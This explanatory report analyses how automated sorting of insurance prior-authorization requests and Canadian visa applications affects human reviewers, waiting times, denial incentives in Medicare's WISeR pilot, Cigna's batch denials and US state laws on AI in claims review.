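At the invented insurer, 10% of all requests deserve denial. The software defers every invalid request and a third of the valid ones, so deferral is three times as common among invalid requests. Deferral therefore triples the odds that a request deserves denial, from 1:9 to 3:9. That is a probability of 25%, so three in four requests in the residual queue still deserve approval. A reviewer who knows only that the software deferred a request should raise the estimate from 10% to 25%, and no further.

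Every file in the queue lacks an automatic approval, so that lack can't help a reviewer tell a bad request from a good one. It is a mistake to count it against a particular file. Someone who has worked in the queue for a month knows from experience that about a quarter of its files deserve denial, a share that already reflects the sorting. If this reviewer triples the odds again because "the software didn't pass it", they go from 1 to 3 to 1 to 1, and the estimate rises from 25% to 50%.

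Reviewers can make the same mistake without thinking about the software's test. Suppose the request form has a box for home exercise, and the software defers every request that leaves it blank. The box is blank on all 100 invalid requests and on 300 valid ones from offices that forgot to fill it in. A reviewer sees the blank box and takes it as further evidence against the request. But the software deferred the request only because the box was blank, so the chance that it deserves denial is still 25%. Counting the deferral and the blank box as separate evidence again raises the estimate to 50%. New evidence would have to come from somewhere else, such as the physician's notes or a call to the office.

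Even 50% would not justify a denial by itself, but it can change the decision when something else looks wrong. Suppose the notes contain a remark that is 30 times as common in invalid requests as in valid ones. The remark would raise an estimate of 25% to 91%, and an estimate of 50% to 97%. At the costs used earlier, a reviewer who must either approve or deny should deny only above 95.2%. Counting the blank box twice therefore turns an approval into a denial.

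Withholding the model's output from officers does not stop it from affecting denials. In Canada's visitor visa system, an officer who has to assess an applicant's eligibility can tell that the software has not approved it. IRCC trains officers not to refuse an application because it lacks an automatic approval, and stated in an earlier briefing that the lack of an approval is not a recommendation to refuse. Both are correct, but officers will notice that the applications they receive are weaker on average than the ones the software approves. It would be more useful to tell officers what share of the applications in their queue qualify, and that this share already accounts for the lack of an automatic approval.

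### When grounds for denial become more common

Sorting also changes what reviewers are used to seeing. Psychologists have studied this by asking people to search for a target, such as a weapon in an image of a bag, and varying how often it appears. In an insurer's queue, the target would be grounds for denial, so a false alarm would be a wrongful denial and a miss would be a wrongful approval.

When targets are rare, people miss more of them and tend to raise fewer false alarms. In the experiment that started this research, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets when half the images had one, but only 40% when 10% did. Their false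 alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.4%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. How often targets appeared barely changed people's ability to tell them from other things, but it changed how much evidence people needed before reporting one. The average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, and experience did not reliably reduce it. The true effect is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts. Larger gaps in frequency also went with larger shifts, and most of the studies compared targets in 2% to 5% of images with targets in about half. The invented insurer's change from 10% to 25% is a much smaller gap.

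If reviewers behaved like these searchers, the residual queue would make them quicker to deny. But other experiments have found the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge 240 research proposals as ethics reviewers would. When the researchers made unethical proposals rarer, participants rejected ambiguous ones they would have accepted before. In another experiment, participants became less willing to call a dot blue when the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%. If reviewers followed this pattern, a queue with more bad requests would make them more lenient, because a mildly weak request looks fine next to several terrible ones.

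Feedback seems to explain much of the conflict. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that people who received feedback were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. Without feedback, the effect disappeared and may have reversed slightly. Insurance reviewers get little feedback, since few patients appeal and wrongful approvals are rarely discovered.

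Reviewers do form expectations, though. *Great expectations* found that a small difference in the initial instructions changed how often people reported false targets in hard searches, even without feedback. A manager who introduces the queue as "the ones the software couldn't clear" is giving this kind of instruction. However, *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that more frequent targets did not increase false alarms, the error that matters most to patients.

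None of these people were reviewing insurance claims or visa applications. A search task has a right answer and takes seconds, while a reviewer may spend minutes on a file, has to give reasons, and may have an employer who wants savings. The mock ethics review is the closest match because its participants judged written proposals. The research is a good reason to expect that the mix of cases affects reviewers, but it doesn't show whether an insurer's reviewers would deny more claims or fewer.

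Even a small shift towards denial could matter. Suppose that, before the software arrived, reviewers read all 1,000 requests and wrongly denied 18 of the 900 valid ones, or 2%. If they were equally likely to make a mistake on any valid file, having the software approve 600 of those files would leave 6 wrongful denials. The reviewers' error rate on the remaining 300 would have to triple, to 6%, before the number returned to 18. But mistakes probably cluster in the difficult files that the software leaves to reviewers. If 15 of the 18 were among those 300, the error rate there was already 5%, and the software prevents only 3 wrongful denials. An increase from 5% to 6% would bring the number back to 18.

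### Flags from other tools

A promise about the tool that approves applications does not cover other tools used to examine them. In 2023 Canada launched the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which finds patterns in cases where officers have confirmed misuse, such as forged documents. IRCC uses these patterns to choose incoming applications for further verification. According to the department, the officers who decide applications do not see the tool's output directly, and a two-step process involving people guards against refusals based only on a flag.

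Learning from confirmed fraud is also risky, because investigators find fraud only where they look. Suppose two groups of 10,000 applications each contain 200 forgeries. If officers verify a random 10% of the first group and a random 40% of the second, they will find about 20 forgeries in the first and 80 in the second. A tool trained on these results could rate the second group as four times as likely to submit forgeries and flag it for even more checks. Verifying a random share of all applications would correct this. The department has said nothing to show that its tool makes this mistake, but the minister's briefing does not mention random verification.

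Immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed believes that flags affect refusals. She told New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that once a file counts as high-risk, officers become more likely to look for reasons to refuse it. She points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. But she has seen risk language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. That could mean that flags rarely affect decisions, or that officers don't record it when they do.

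In an extreme example from American insurance, former Cigna employees told ProPublica that an algorithm flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests or procedures claimed, and that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. On this account, the algorithm's flag effectively determined each denial, even though a doctor formally made it.

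### Canada's assurance and applicants' experience

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares Canada's official assurances about its visitor visa software with applicants' accounts. One of these assurances is IRCC's (2022) promise that the software never refuses applications or recommends refusal. The researchers analysed IRCC's impact assessment and the National Research Council's review of the system. They then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, used software to group them by topic, and read the posts in the three groups specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the total.

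The impact assessment contains 65 questions about risk, only nine of which require a written explanation. It rates the system's overall impact as moderate but its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software makes only positive decisions. It also states that officers receive neither the sorting rules nor the system's analysis. This prevents a misleading score from influencing officers, but they can still infer that the system did not approve an application when they have to assess eligibility themselves.

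The applicants on Reddit knew far less than the documents imply. One described a friend whom Canada had refused a transit visa for lack of money, although he had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Others guessed at acceptable bank balances or asked whether an American visa would speed things up. Das and colleagues identify three gaps:

- **Knowledge.** Auditors can follow the system's rules, while applicants try to reconstruct them from other people's refusals.
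- **Nationality.** The documents describe uniform procedures, but applicants think that their passport affects how closely officers examine them.
- **Time.** The assessment treats the effects as moderate and reversible, while applicants write about weddings, job offers and a parent's help after a birth.

The researchers add that applicants who guess at hidden criteria may misrepresent themselves to fit them, and so bring more scrutiny on later applicants.

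The study shows that official transparency doesn't reach the people it is supposed to reassure, but it can't show that sorting causes refusals. The roughly 160 Reddit posts came from people who chose to write, so they aren't a representative sample, and deleted posts were missing. The researchers had no refusal rates and couldn't tell how the software had sorted any applicant. Officers might have refused the man with the layover in the same way before 2018.

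The department told New Canadian Media that its tools are mainly rule-based, operate under human oversight and do not make or alter decisions. It also said that refused applicants receive written reasons. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, replied that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software classified them, and that their records include no simple note of whether the software was involved. Tao (2025), in *Fair Process*, argues that automation has changed how officers reach decisions in ways that courts struggle to examine.

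The official statement that the tools don't refuse applications or recommend refusal may be accurate, but it describes only what the software produces. Critics are asking what officers do with the applications the software leaves for them to decide, and answering that requires refusal data.

### Remedies and tests

Canada has adopted training as its remedy, but the department has published no measurement of how training affects refusals. The experiments give little reason for confidence. Levari and colleagues told some participants that blue dots would become rarer, told others to stay consistent, and offered a further group $10 bonuses for consistency. Judgments still shifted in all three groups. Reviewers who learn the queue's actual share of valid requests might do better, because they could use that number to correct themselves, but nobody seems to have tested this.

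**Mixing approvable cases into the queue** reduces both the share of bad requests and the meaning of a file's presence there. The invented insurer could add some of the 600 requests that its software approves each day, without marking them:

| Approved requests added | Files to review | Share that deserves denial | Extra cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 25% | 0 |
| 60 | 460 | 21.7% | 3,000 |
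| 200 | 600 | 16.7% | 10,000 |
| 600 | 1,000 | 10% | 30,000 |

Restoring the original mix would mean reviewing everything, so the insurer would lose all the time it had saved. Adding 60 requests would use up little of that time, but 87% of the files would still be ones that the software had deferred. Those 60 requests are more useful for testing how strict the reviewers are. If reviewers want to deny a request that the software approved, an expert can check which decision was right. The approval should stand in the meantime, so no patient loses coverage because of the test.

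Canada's blind audit of visitor visa approvals also put approvable files in front of officers, but it did not measure whether those files changed how officers treated the others. Hospitals and airports have the reverse problem. Their targets are too rare, so researchers have tried adding more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases among mammograms did not catch more cancers than having two people read each one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes people's tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn. These results don't transfer directly to a queue that needs more valid requests, but they are a reason not to assume that planting a few will be enough.

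The insurer would get the clearest evidence by randomly dividing both its requests and its reviewers into two groups. One group of reviewers would get a sorted queue, and the other would get every request assigned to it, with the software's results recorded but hidden. The insurer would then compare denial rates only for the requests that the software deferred or would have deferred. Each reviewer would need to stay in one group, because the skin lesion study found that the frequency people experienced in one block of images affected their judgments in the next.

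The test has to be large. If sorting doubled wrongful denials in the full queue from 6 to 12 a day, the queue's denial rate would rise only from 24% to 25.5%. Detecting that increase reliably takes about 13,000 deferred requests in each group, or 65 working days at the invented insurer, and more if reviewers differ a lot. Reading the extra 300 requests a day would cost 975,000 in total, which is less than the cost of nine days of the wrongful denials that the test is meant to detect.

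An insurer with an adjustable approval threshold has a cheaper way to measure how human review affects denials. If the threshold is 95%, reviewers read a request that scores 94%, while a nearly identical one that scores 96% is approved automatically. The share of 94% requests that reviewers deny shows roughly how many denials near the threshold result from sending requests to review instead of approving them. Experts can then judge how many of those denials were wrong. ProPublica reports no such comparison by EviCore.

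Sutter wants insurers to publish outcomes separately for requests that AI sends to reviewers and those it doesn't. This comparison alone would prove little, because the hypothetical insurer's denial rate would be 24% among requests sent to reviewers and zero among the rest even if the sorting didn't influence reviewers. The monthly share of requests sent to reviewers would be more useful to outsiders, because they could see when an insurer changed how readily its AI approves requests.

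Organisations can use existing records to compare refusals before and after launch, but the raw refusal rates are misleading because reviewers see only the deferred files after launch. With the earlier error rates, reviewers who read all 1,000 requests would deny 108 of them, or 10.8%. If the software sorted the requests first, reviewers would deny 96 of the 400 files they read, or 24%. The rate more than doubles although they deny 12 fewer people. A fair comparison would run the software on old applications, find the ones it would have deferred, and compare their refusal rate with that of similar applications deferred after launch.

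Changes in who applies could still distort the result. ProPublica found that cardiology requests fell by 38% in a little over a year while EviCore was reviewing scans for Vermont's Medicaid programme. Canada could partly correct for such changes because its visitor visa software covered China and India years before other countries. If refusals of comparable applications rose for China and India in 2018 and 2019 but not elsewhere, that would be evidence of indirect influence, although researchers would need to rule out changes specific to those two countries. According to New Canadian Media, no independent review has yet examined whether the sorting system produces uneven outcomes.

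## Review capacity and turnaround deadlines

An insurer that automates 60% of its requests saves much less than 60% of its reviewers' time, because software mostly handles the requests that people could have cleared quickly. Suppose an easy request at the hypothetical insurer takes a reviewer 6 minutes and a hard one takes 20. Reviewing all 1,000 requests takes 600 × 6 + 400 × 20 = 11,600 minutes a day. Once software approves the 600 easy ones, 8,000 minutes of work remain, a saving of 31%.

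The 20 minutes assume that reviewers have the model's help, such as a summary of the file. If the insurer withholds that help and a hard file then takes 25 minutes, the queue takes 10,000 minutes a day and the saving falls to 14%. (An insurer whose reviewers never had any AI help would start from 13,600 minutes, so its saving would be 26%. A vendor's claim about time saved means little without the starting point.)

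Withholding AI help may still be worth the extra time. If the earlier price of 50 per review covers 20 minutes, the extra 2,000 minutes cost 5,000 a day, a quarter of the cost of one wrongful denial. Withholding help would break even if it prevented one wrongful denial every four days. The experiments on AI help didn't involve insurance files, so nobody knows whether it would.

### Why queues grow near full capacity

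Suppose each reviewer works 450 minutes a day. The table shows each workload as a share of what the team can do.

| Daily work | 27 reviewers (12,150 minutes) | 18 reviewers (8,100 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 requests, with AI help (11,600 minutes) | 95% | 143% |
| 400 hard requests, with AI help (8,000 minutes) | 66% | 99% |
| 400 hard requests, help withheld (10,000 minutes) | 82% | 123% |

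A manager who cut staff in line with the number of requests would keep 11 of the 27 reviewers, who would face 162% of the work they could do. Cutting to 18 would roughly match the 31% drop in work by removing a third of the staff, but it would leave the whole team only 100 spare minutes a day, even with AI help.

A team needs spare time to recover from days when it falls behind. If two of the 18 reviewers are ill for a day, the team loses 900 minutes and ends the day 800 minutes behind. It then needs eight normal days to catch up. A team of 27 with the same workload would not fall behind.

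In the simplest model in queueing theory, one reviewer handles requests that arrive at random and vary in length. The average wait before a review starts is the average length of a review multiplied by load ÷ (1 − load), where load is the share of the reviewer's available time spent on reviews. At a load of 66%, the average wait is about as long as two reviews. At 82% it is nearly 5 reviews, at 95% it is 19 and at 99% it is 99. A team that shares one queue has much shorter waits than a lone reviewer, but its waits also rise steeply as load approaches 100%.

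The 18 reviewers finish 324 files a day and receive 400, or 123% of their capacity, so the backlog grows by 76 files a day. After about 21 working days, a new request would wait more than five working days, which is enough to miss a deadline of seven calendar days.

### Where Canada's saved time went

Faster approvals help the people still in the queue only if the organisation uses some of the saved time on their cases. Canada's immigration department planned to do this with a tool it launched in April 2021 for spouses and partners applying from within Canada. In *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, which reports to Parliament, checked whether the department had done so.

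The department had expected that dividing applicants into two groups would not significantly harm either group if it moved staff to keep their waits roughly equal. In 2022, applications took an average of 7.7 months when the tool approved eligibility and 9.5 months when officers assessed them manually. The department had not moved staff as planned or monitored whether the tool was shortening waits overall. It knew that manual applications were falling behind while it completed automated ones to meet higher admission targets, but had no plan to reduce the gap.

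The delay varied by nationality. The tool sent nearly all applications from Haitian citizens to manual processing, and these applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Applicants from India and South Korea received automatic approvals more often and waited less time than average.

The tool may not have caused the whole gap. The auditors accepted that conditions in particular countries could make manual applications more complex, but found that the department had never measured how much complexity affected waiting times. But the 9.5 months may understate the manual wait. If the average covers only completed applications, it leaves out people still waiting at the end of the year. The average age of the programme's backlog rose from 27 to 47 months during 2022.

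Admission targets made the trade-off harsher than it would be at an insurer. The department completes a roughly fixed number of permanent residence applications each year, so speeding up one group delays another unless the target rises. Across the family programmes, it completed more than 21,000 applications within six months of receiving them, while at least 25,000 older ones were still pending at the end of the year.

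Delay also created more work. In a sample of backlogged applications from eight programmes, more than a third contained an expired medical exam, so the applicant needed a new one. An insurer's backlog could grow in a similar way, as physicians call and records go out of date.

The department agreed to monitor the effects of its automated tools and reallocate staff after further analysis. But in IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, it said that full alignment of waiting times was neither expected nor possible, because manual cases tend to be more complex. It aimed for both groups to meet the service standard, which is a weaker aim than equal waits. The 2022 averages of 7.7 and 9.5 months were both already within the 12 months the department then expected for this programme. The briefing contains no new waiting times, so it doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed.

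### American deadlines and what happens when they pass

When Canada's department misses a service standard, the application simply keeps waiting. American rules for prior authorization attach legal consequences to some missed deadlines.

The federal government's 2024 Interoperability and Prior Authorization final rule tightened several of these deadlines. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had seven calendar days, down from 14, to decide a standard request for medical care and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. Medicaid managed care plans must meet the same limits starting with the contract year that begins in 2026. The limits don't cover drugs or ACA Marketplace plans.

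| Coverage | Standard request | Urgent request | If the insurer misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, medical care | 7 days | 72 hours | Counts as a denial, which the patient can appeal |
| Medicaid managed care, medical care | 7 days | 72 hours | Counts as a denial, which the patient can appeal |
| Medicare drug plans | 72 hours | 24 hours | The plan must send the case to an independent reviewer |
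| Employer and Marketplace plans | 15 days | 72 hours | The patient can usually skip the insurer's own appeal |

Some states instead treat a request as approved if the insurer misses the deadline. Insurers can also extend some deadlines. A Medicare Advantage plan, for example, can take up to 14 more days if it needs evidence that might change a denial from an out-of-network physician.

Treating a missed deadline as a denial lets patients appeal when an insurer never decides. But it undermines the promise that a person makes every denial. If software defers a request and nobody reads it in time, the patient legally has a denial that no clinician made.

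The four outcomes have very different consequences. Suppose the overloaded team of 18 leaves 76 files a day unread at the deadline, and a quarter of those files deserve denial, the same share as in the whole queue.

| When the deadline passes | Result for 76 late files | How it changes the insurer's incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by default | 19 wrongful approvals, costing 19,000 | Finish on time, or deny quickly to stop the clock |
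| Denial by default | 57 wrongful denials, costing 1,140,000 if none is reversed | Delay saves money on treatment |
| Extension | No wrongful decisions yet, but 57 patients with valid requests keep waiting | Less reason to hire |
| Escalation to an outside reviewer | 76 extra reviews and the outside reviewer's mistakes | Finish on time, if the insurer pays for the extra reviews |

Approving requests automatically when a deadline passes makes delay expensive for the insurer, which can afford to hire more reviewers. This default is more dangerous for patients when the treatment itself can injure them than when a wrongful approval mostly wastes money. A reviewer with ten files due by five o'clock can also avoid automatic approvals by denying all ten for insufficient evidence, so a regulator that adopts this default should watch for a rise in denials just before deadlines.

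When deadlines expire, the 76 oldest files are approved regardless of their merits. If the insurer expects to miss the deadline, it would do better to approve the 76 files least likely to have grounds for denial. If 8% of those deserve denial, it would make about 6 wrongful approvals instead of 19.

### WISeR and vendors paid for denials

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely required prior authorization before the WISeR pilot. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) hired six technology companies, one for each pilot state, and plans to run the pilot through 2031. The pilot covers services including spinal steroid injections, nerve stimulators, knee operations and skin substitutes (materials for covering wounds).

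According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot aims to approve requests automatically wherever possible and have a clinician review every denial. Vendors have three days to answer a standard request and two days to answer an urgent one. Physicians can resubmit a denied request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. They can also skip prior authorization, but then the vendor reviews the claim after treatment and before Medicare pays, so the physician or patient may have to pay.

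Vendors earn money from denials and nothing from approvals. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for a denied request starts from what Medicare usually spends on the service in that region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the vendor's accuracy and speed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued CMS for its records, puts the vendors' share at up to 20% of the savings. The advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered puts it at up to 25% in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. The newsletter also reports that CMS's actuary warned that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

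CMS points to several safeguards. It audits decisions, pays a vendor only once per patient for each service, and makes the vendor cover the cost of every resubmission. A vendor loses its payment if the physician or patient gets a denial reversed. CMS can also end the contract of a vendor that performs badly.

These measures make careless denials less profitable, but some are weak. According to records EFF released in September 2026, a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%. A vendor whose rate fell by 10% could make up the loss by issuing about 11% more paid denials. Recovering payments after a reversal works only if someone contests the denial. Unlimited resubmissions probably help more, because resubmitting is easier than filing a formal appeal. However, each attempt takes time that a patient in pain may not have.

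CMS also gave the vendors little time to prepare. About a month before launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. This protects patients from wrongful denials, but it defeats the purpose of the review.

Even that plan did not prevent delays for patients in Ohio. In feedback from March 2026, physicians there reported waits of weeks, including one of more than six weeks for the tracking number that Medicare requires on a claim. Approving a request quickly does little good if the next step takes days. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Arizona, Medicare refused to pay for treatments the vendor had already authorised because the tracking numbers often arrived days later.

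The official deadline also excludes some of this waiting. The 72-hour limit applies only to the vendor, so a request that a physician sends through one of Medicare's regional payment contractors can take longer without breaching it. Even so, vendors missed the deadline for a significant number of requests in the first months, and one request went unanswered for 83 days.

Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix in Washington state, denied more requests than it approved. In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first try, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. The Texas vendor, Cohere Health, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, which would leave denials to its clinicians.

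High denial rates do not prove that the decisions were wrong, since CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, and some first attempts fail over missing paperwork. But some patients lost time. Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington who could not walk because of back pain, received a denial three weeks after his clinic prescribed an injection, then waited another four weeks for approval. Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, spent ten hours on the road for one injection because nobody had told him before his first trip that he needed permission.

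Abe Sutton, who heads CMS's innovation centre, told The Arizona Republic in April that the agency was monitoring the pilot closely and would act if it created "inappropriate barriers to access". CMS ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing its turnaround times, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. Within three months of launch, CMS had asked at least four of the six vendors for information or a corrective plan, TechTarget reported in November, citing EFF's records. EFF had released more than 800 further pages in October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*).

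The fall in treatments described earlier is the clearest result so far. Services outside the pilot showed no significant change, so a general decline in care is an unlikely explanation. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said in a statement quoted by HealthDay that they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. If most of it was wasteful, the pilot is saving money and sparing patients needless procedures, but if much of it was necessary, some of the savings come from wrongful denials or from treatments that physicians gave up requesting. CMS could find out by auditing a random sample of denials and following up with the patients.

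### Cheaper reviews and more of them

Lower review costs can lead an organisation to review more services. If 10% of requests for a service should be denied, a perfect review that costs 50 is worthwhile only when a wrongful approval costs more than 500. If software cuts the cost of a review to 5, that threshold falls to 50. An insurer could then justify reviewing routine blood tests and short courses of therapy that it used to cover without review.

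The total workload could rise even though each review costs less. Suppose the hypothetical insurer adds 1,000 daily requests for cheaper services, with the same mix of easy and hard ones. Its reviewers would have 16,000 minutes of work a day, 38% more than before it bought the software. If they denied 2% of the valid requests in the new queue, six patients a day would lose coverage for care that had previously needed no permission.

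The WISeR pilot shows how a payer can extend review, but it does not yet show that low costs are the reason. Yaver (2026) points out in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that CMS announced the pilot within days of celebrating private insurers' promise to cut back on prior authorization. In a June 2025 planning document, CMS considered adding air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans, all of which are expensive. In November, after Senate Republicans had blocked an attempt to end the pilot, CMS was still planning to expand it.

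The current list already includes services that account for little of the spending. Skin substitutes made up 83% of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR services nationwide in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. CMS reviews them only in pilot states that already have a local coverage rule for them. In the other pilot states, patients and physicians handle paperwork for the remaining services, but CMS does not review the largest source of spending.

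A payer can limit this spread by counting burdens that don't appear in its budget, including physicians' time, patients' waits and wrongful denials. It can also set an end date for every new review requirement and renew the requirement only if a sample of decisions shows that the review prevented more harm than it caused.

### What a manager can do about an overloaded queue

Suppose the invented insurer has 18 reviewers, withholds AI help and faces 123% of the work they can do. Its manager has four main options:

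| Choice | New load | Main error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hire seven reviewers | 89% | Mistakes of both kinds while they learn |
| Let software approve 110 more requests a day | 90% | Wrongful approvals |
| Stop reviewing services or physicians that account for 110 files in the queue each day | 90% | Wrongful approvals, and more unneeded requests over time |
| Give reviewers AI help again | 99% | Wrongful denials when reviewers follow mistaken output |

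Hiring clinicians costs about 7,900 a day at the price used above, less than half the cost of one wrongful denial. It is the best long-term choice if the manager can find qualified people, but recruiting and training them may take months.

Widening the approval channel takes effect immediately. If 10% of the 110 safest files deserve denial, the insurer makes 11 more wrongful approvals a day, costing 11,000. But about two patients a day avoid a wrongful denial by a reviewer, a benefit worth 40,000. Long waits strengthen the case. If waiting does harm worth 500 to a patient with a valid request, the approval threshold rises from 5% to about 37%, even when reviewers make no mistakes. The manager should still audit the newly approved group separately.

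Dropping reviews also saves physicians the trouble of sending requests. WISeR plans to do this with a "gold card", which exempts physicians whose requests nearly always meet the rules. According to Virtix Health's *Introducing the WISeR Gold Carding Program*, a physician may lose the exemption if fewer than 80% of audited cases pass, a threshold that rises to 90% in January 2027. At 80%, a physician could stay exempt even if one in five treatments failed the coverage rules. The exemption applies to every service in the pilot, so unless Virtix checks each service separately, a physician could earn it on routine injections and then use it for skin substitutes.

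Restoring AI help would not fix the queue by itself, because reviewers would still be at 99% of capacity, with no slack to cover a sick day. It would also bring back the risk that withholding the help was meant to remove, though that risk should be smaller if the AI only finds pages and dates.

If the manager does nothing, reviewers will have about 20 minutes for files that need 25. Some will skim, and they can easily miss the one line that supports approval. If haste raises their wrongful denial rate from 2% to 4%, six more patients a day will lose coverage, at a cost of 120,000, about 15 times what the seven extra reviewers would cost.

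## What the law requires before a denial

Laws on automated review control up to four things: who makes the denial, what that person must examine, what the software may do, and what the organisation must disclose. Rules about who decides are the oldest and, as a dispute over Cigna shows, the easiest to satisfy. A clinician who skims a file to meet a deadline can still comply with a law that requires only that a clinician decide.

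### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, was short of vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying in a letter signed by one of its doctors that the test was not medically necessary. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that the same doctor had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

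Former Cigna employees described PxDx to ProPublica as a system of diagnosis checks and batch signatures. According to internal Cigna documents, the company's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer denied it on medical grounds. A doctor signed these denials, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. The documents are good evidence of how little time the doctors spent, but they don't show how many denials were wrong.

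Cigna disputes the description. It said in 2023 that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine tests and never keeps anyone from getting care, because it runs after treatment. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, from KFF Health News, quotes a Cigna spokesperson as saying that the claims-denial process "is not powered by AI". Whether PxDx counts as AI may decide which laws apply, since a law that mentions only artificial intelligence might not cover a fixed list of matching codes.

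Six patients sued Cigna in July 2023, according to the federal court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. The health plan required a medical director to determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by using the system. Courthouse News reported that Drozd rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

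By Cigna's account of the order, Drozd dismissed all six patients' claims for benefits. Three of the six can still pursue claims that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly. At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so Drozd has not found that Cigna did what the patients allege. His reasoning also depends on the plan's wording, and an insurer that promised less in its plan might have won. In the latest reported step, the patients asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

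### Four American rules compared

| Rule | Who must decide | What that person must examine | What software may not do | What the insurer must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | A licensed clinician competent in the relevant field | The physician's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | Deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | Its use and oversight of the tool, and the reasons for each denial |
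| Arizona, HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Each denial individually, without specifying any records | No separate limit | Nothing in this law |
| Utah, SB 319 | A reviewer using independent medical judgment | Not specified in published summaries | Replace that judgment | Its use of AI, its requirements, and its approval and denial statistics |
| Medicare Advantage | A health care professional must review the denial | The patient's individual circumstances | Decide medical necessity without considering those circumstances | Nothing specific to AI |

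California law already allowed only a competent clinician to deny care as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) added rules for "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", a phrase broad enough to avoid an argument like the one over PxDx. The bill also lists what the clinician must consider. A denial notice to a physician must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so a doctor who signs thousands of denials is likely to receive calls about them.

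The more natural reading of the California bill is that it permits automatic approvals but not automatic denials. Its ban on software covers only denials, delays and modifications. One sentence could seem to prohibit automatic approvals as well, because it reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, and an approval is also a determination. But that sentence refers back to a subsection that covers only denials and modifications. The bill also sets conditions elsewhere for determinations that software makes, which would be odd if software could make none.

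The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since mid-2026, requires the medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. According to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, an earlier version prohibited the use of AI to deny care for any reason involving medical judgment, but the enacted law does not mention AI.

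That wording sensibly covers a nurse's recommendation as well as a machine's, since a reviewer can defer to either. It should also rule out signing denials in batches. But the director may still adopt the software's recommendation after an individual review, and the law doesn't specify how thorough that review must be. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) nevertheless counts Arizona among four states that passed bills in 2025 to prohibit insurers from using AI to deny care.

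Utah relies more on disclosure. From January 2027, insurers there must tell the state, physicians and patients that they use AI and publish their approval and denial statistics, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). A general notice has limited use for a patient because she still can't tell whether AI affected her request. The statistics are more useful because anyone can use them to compare insurers or look for a sudden change.

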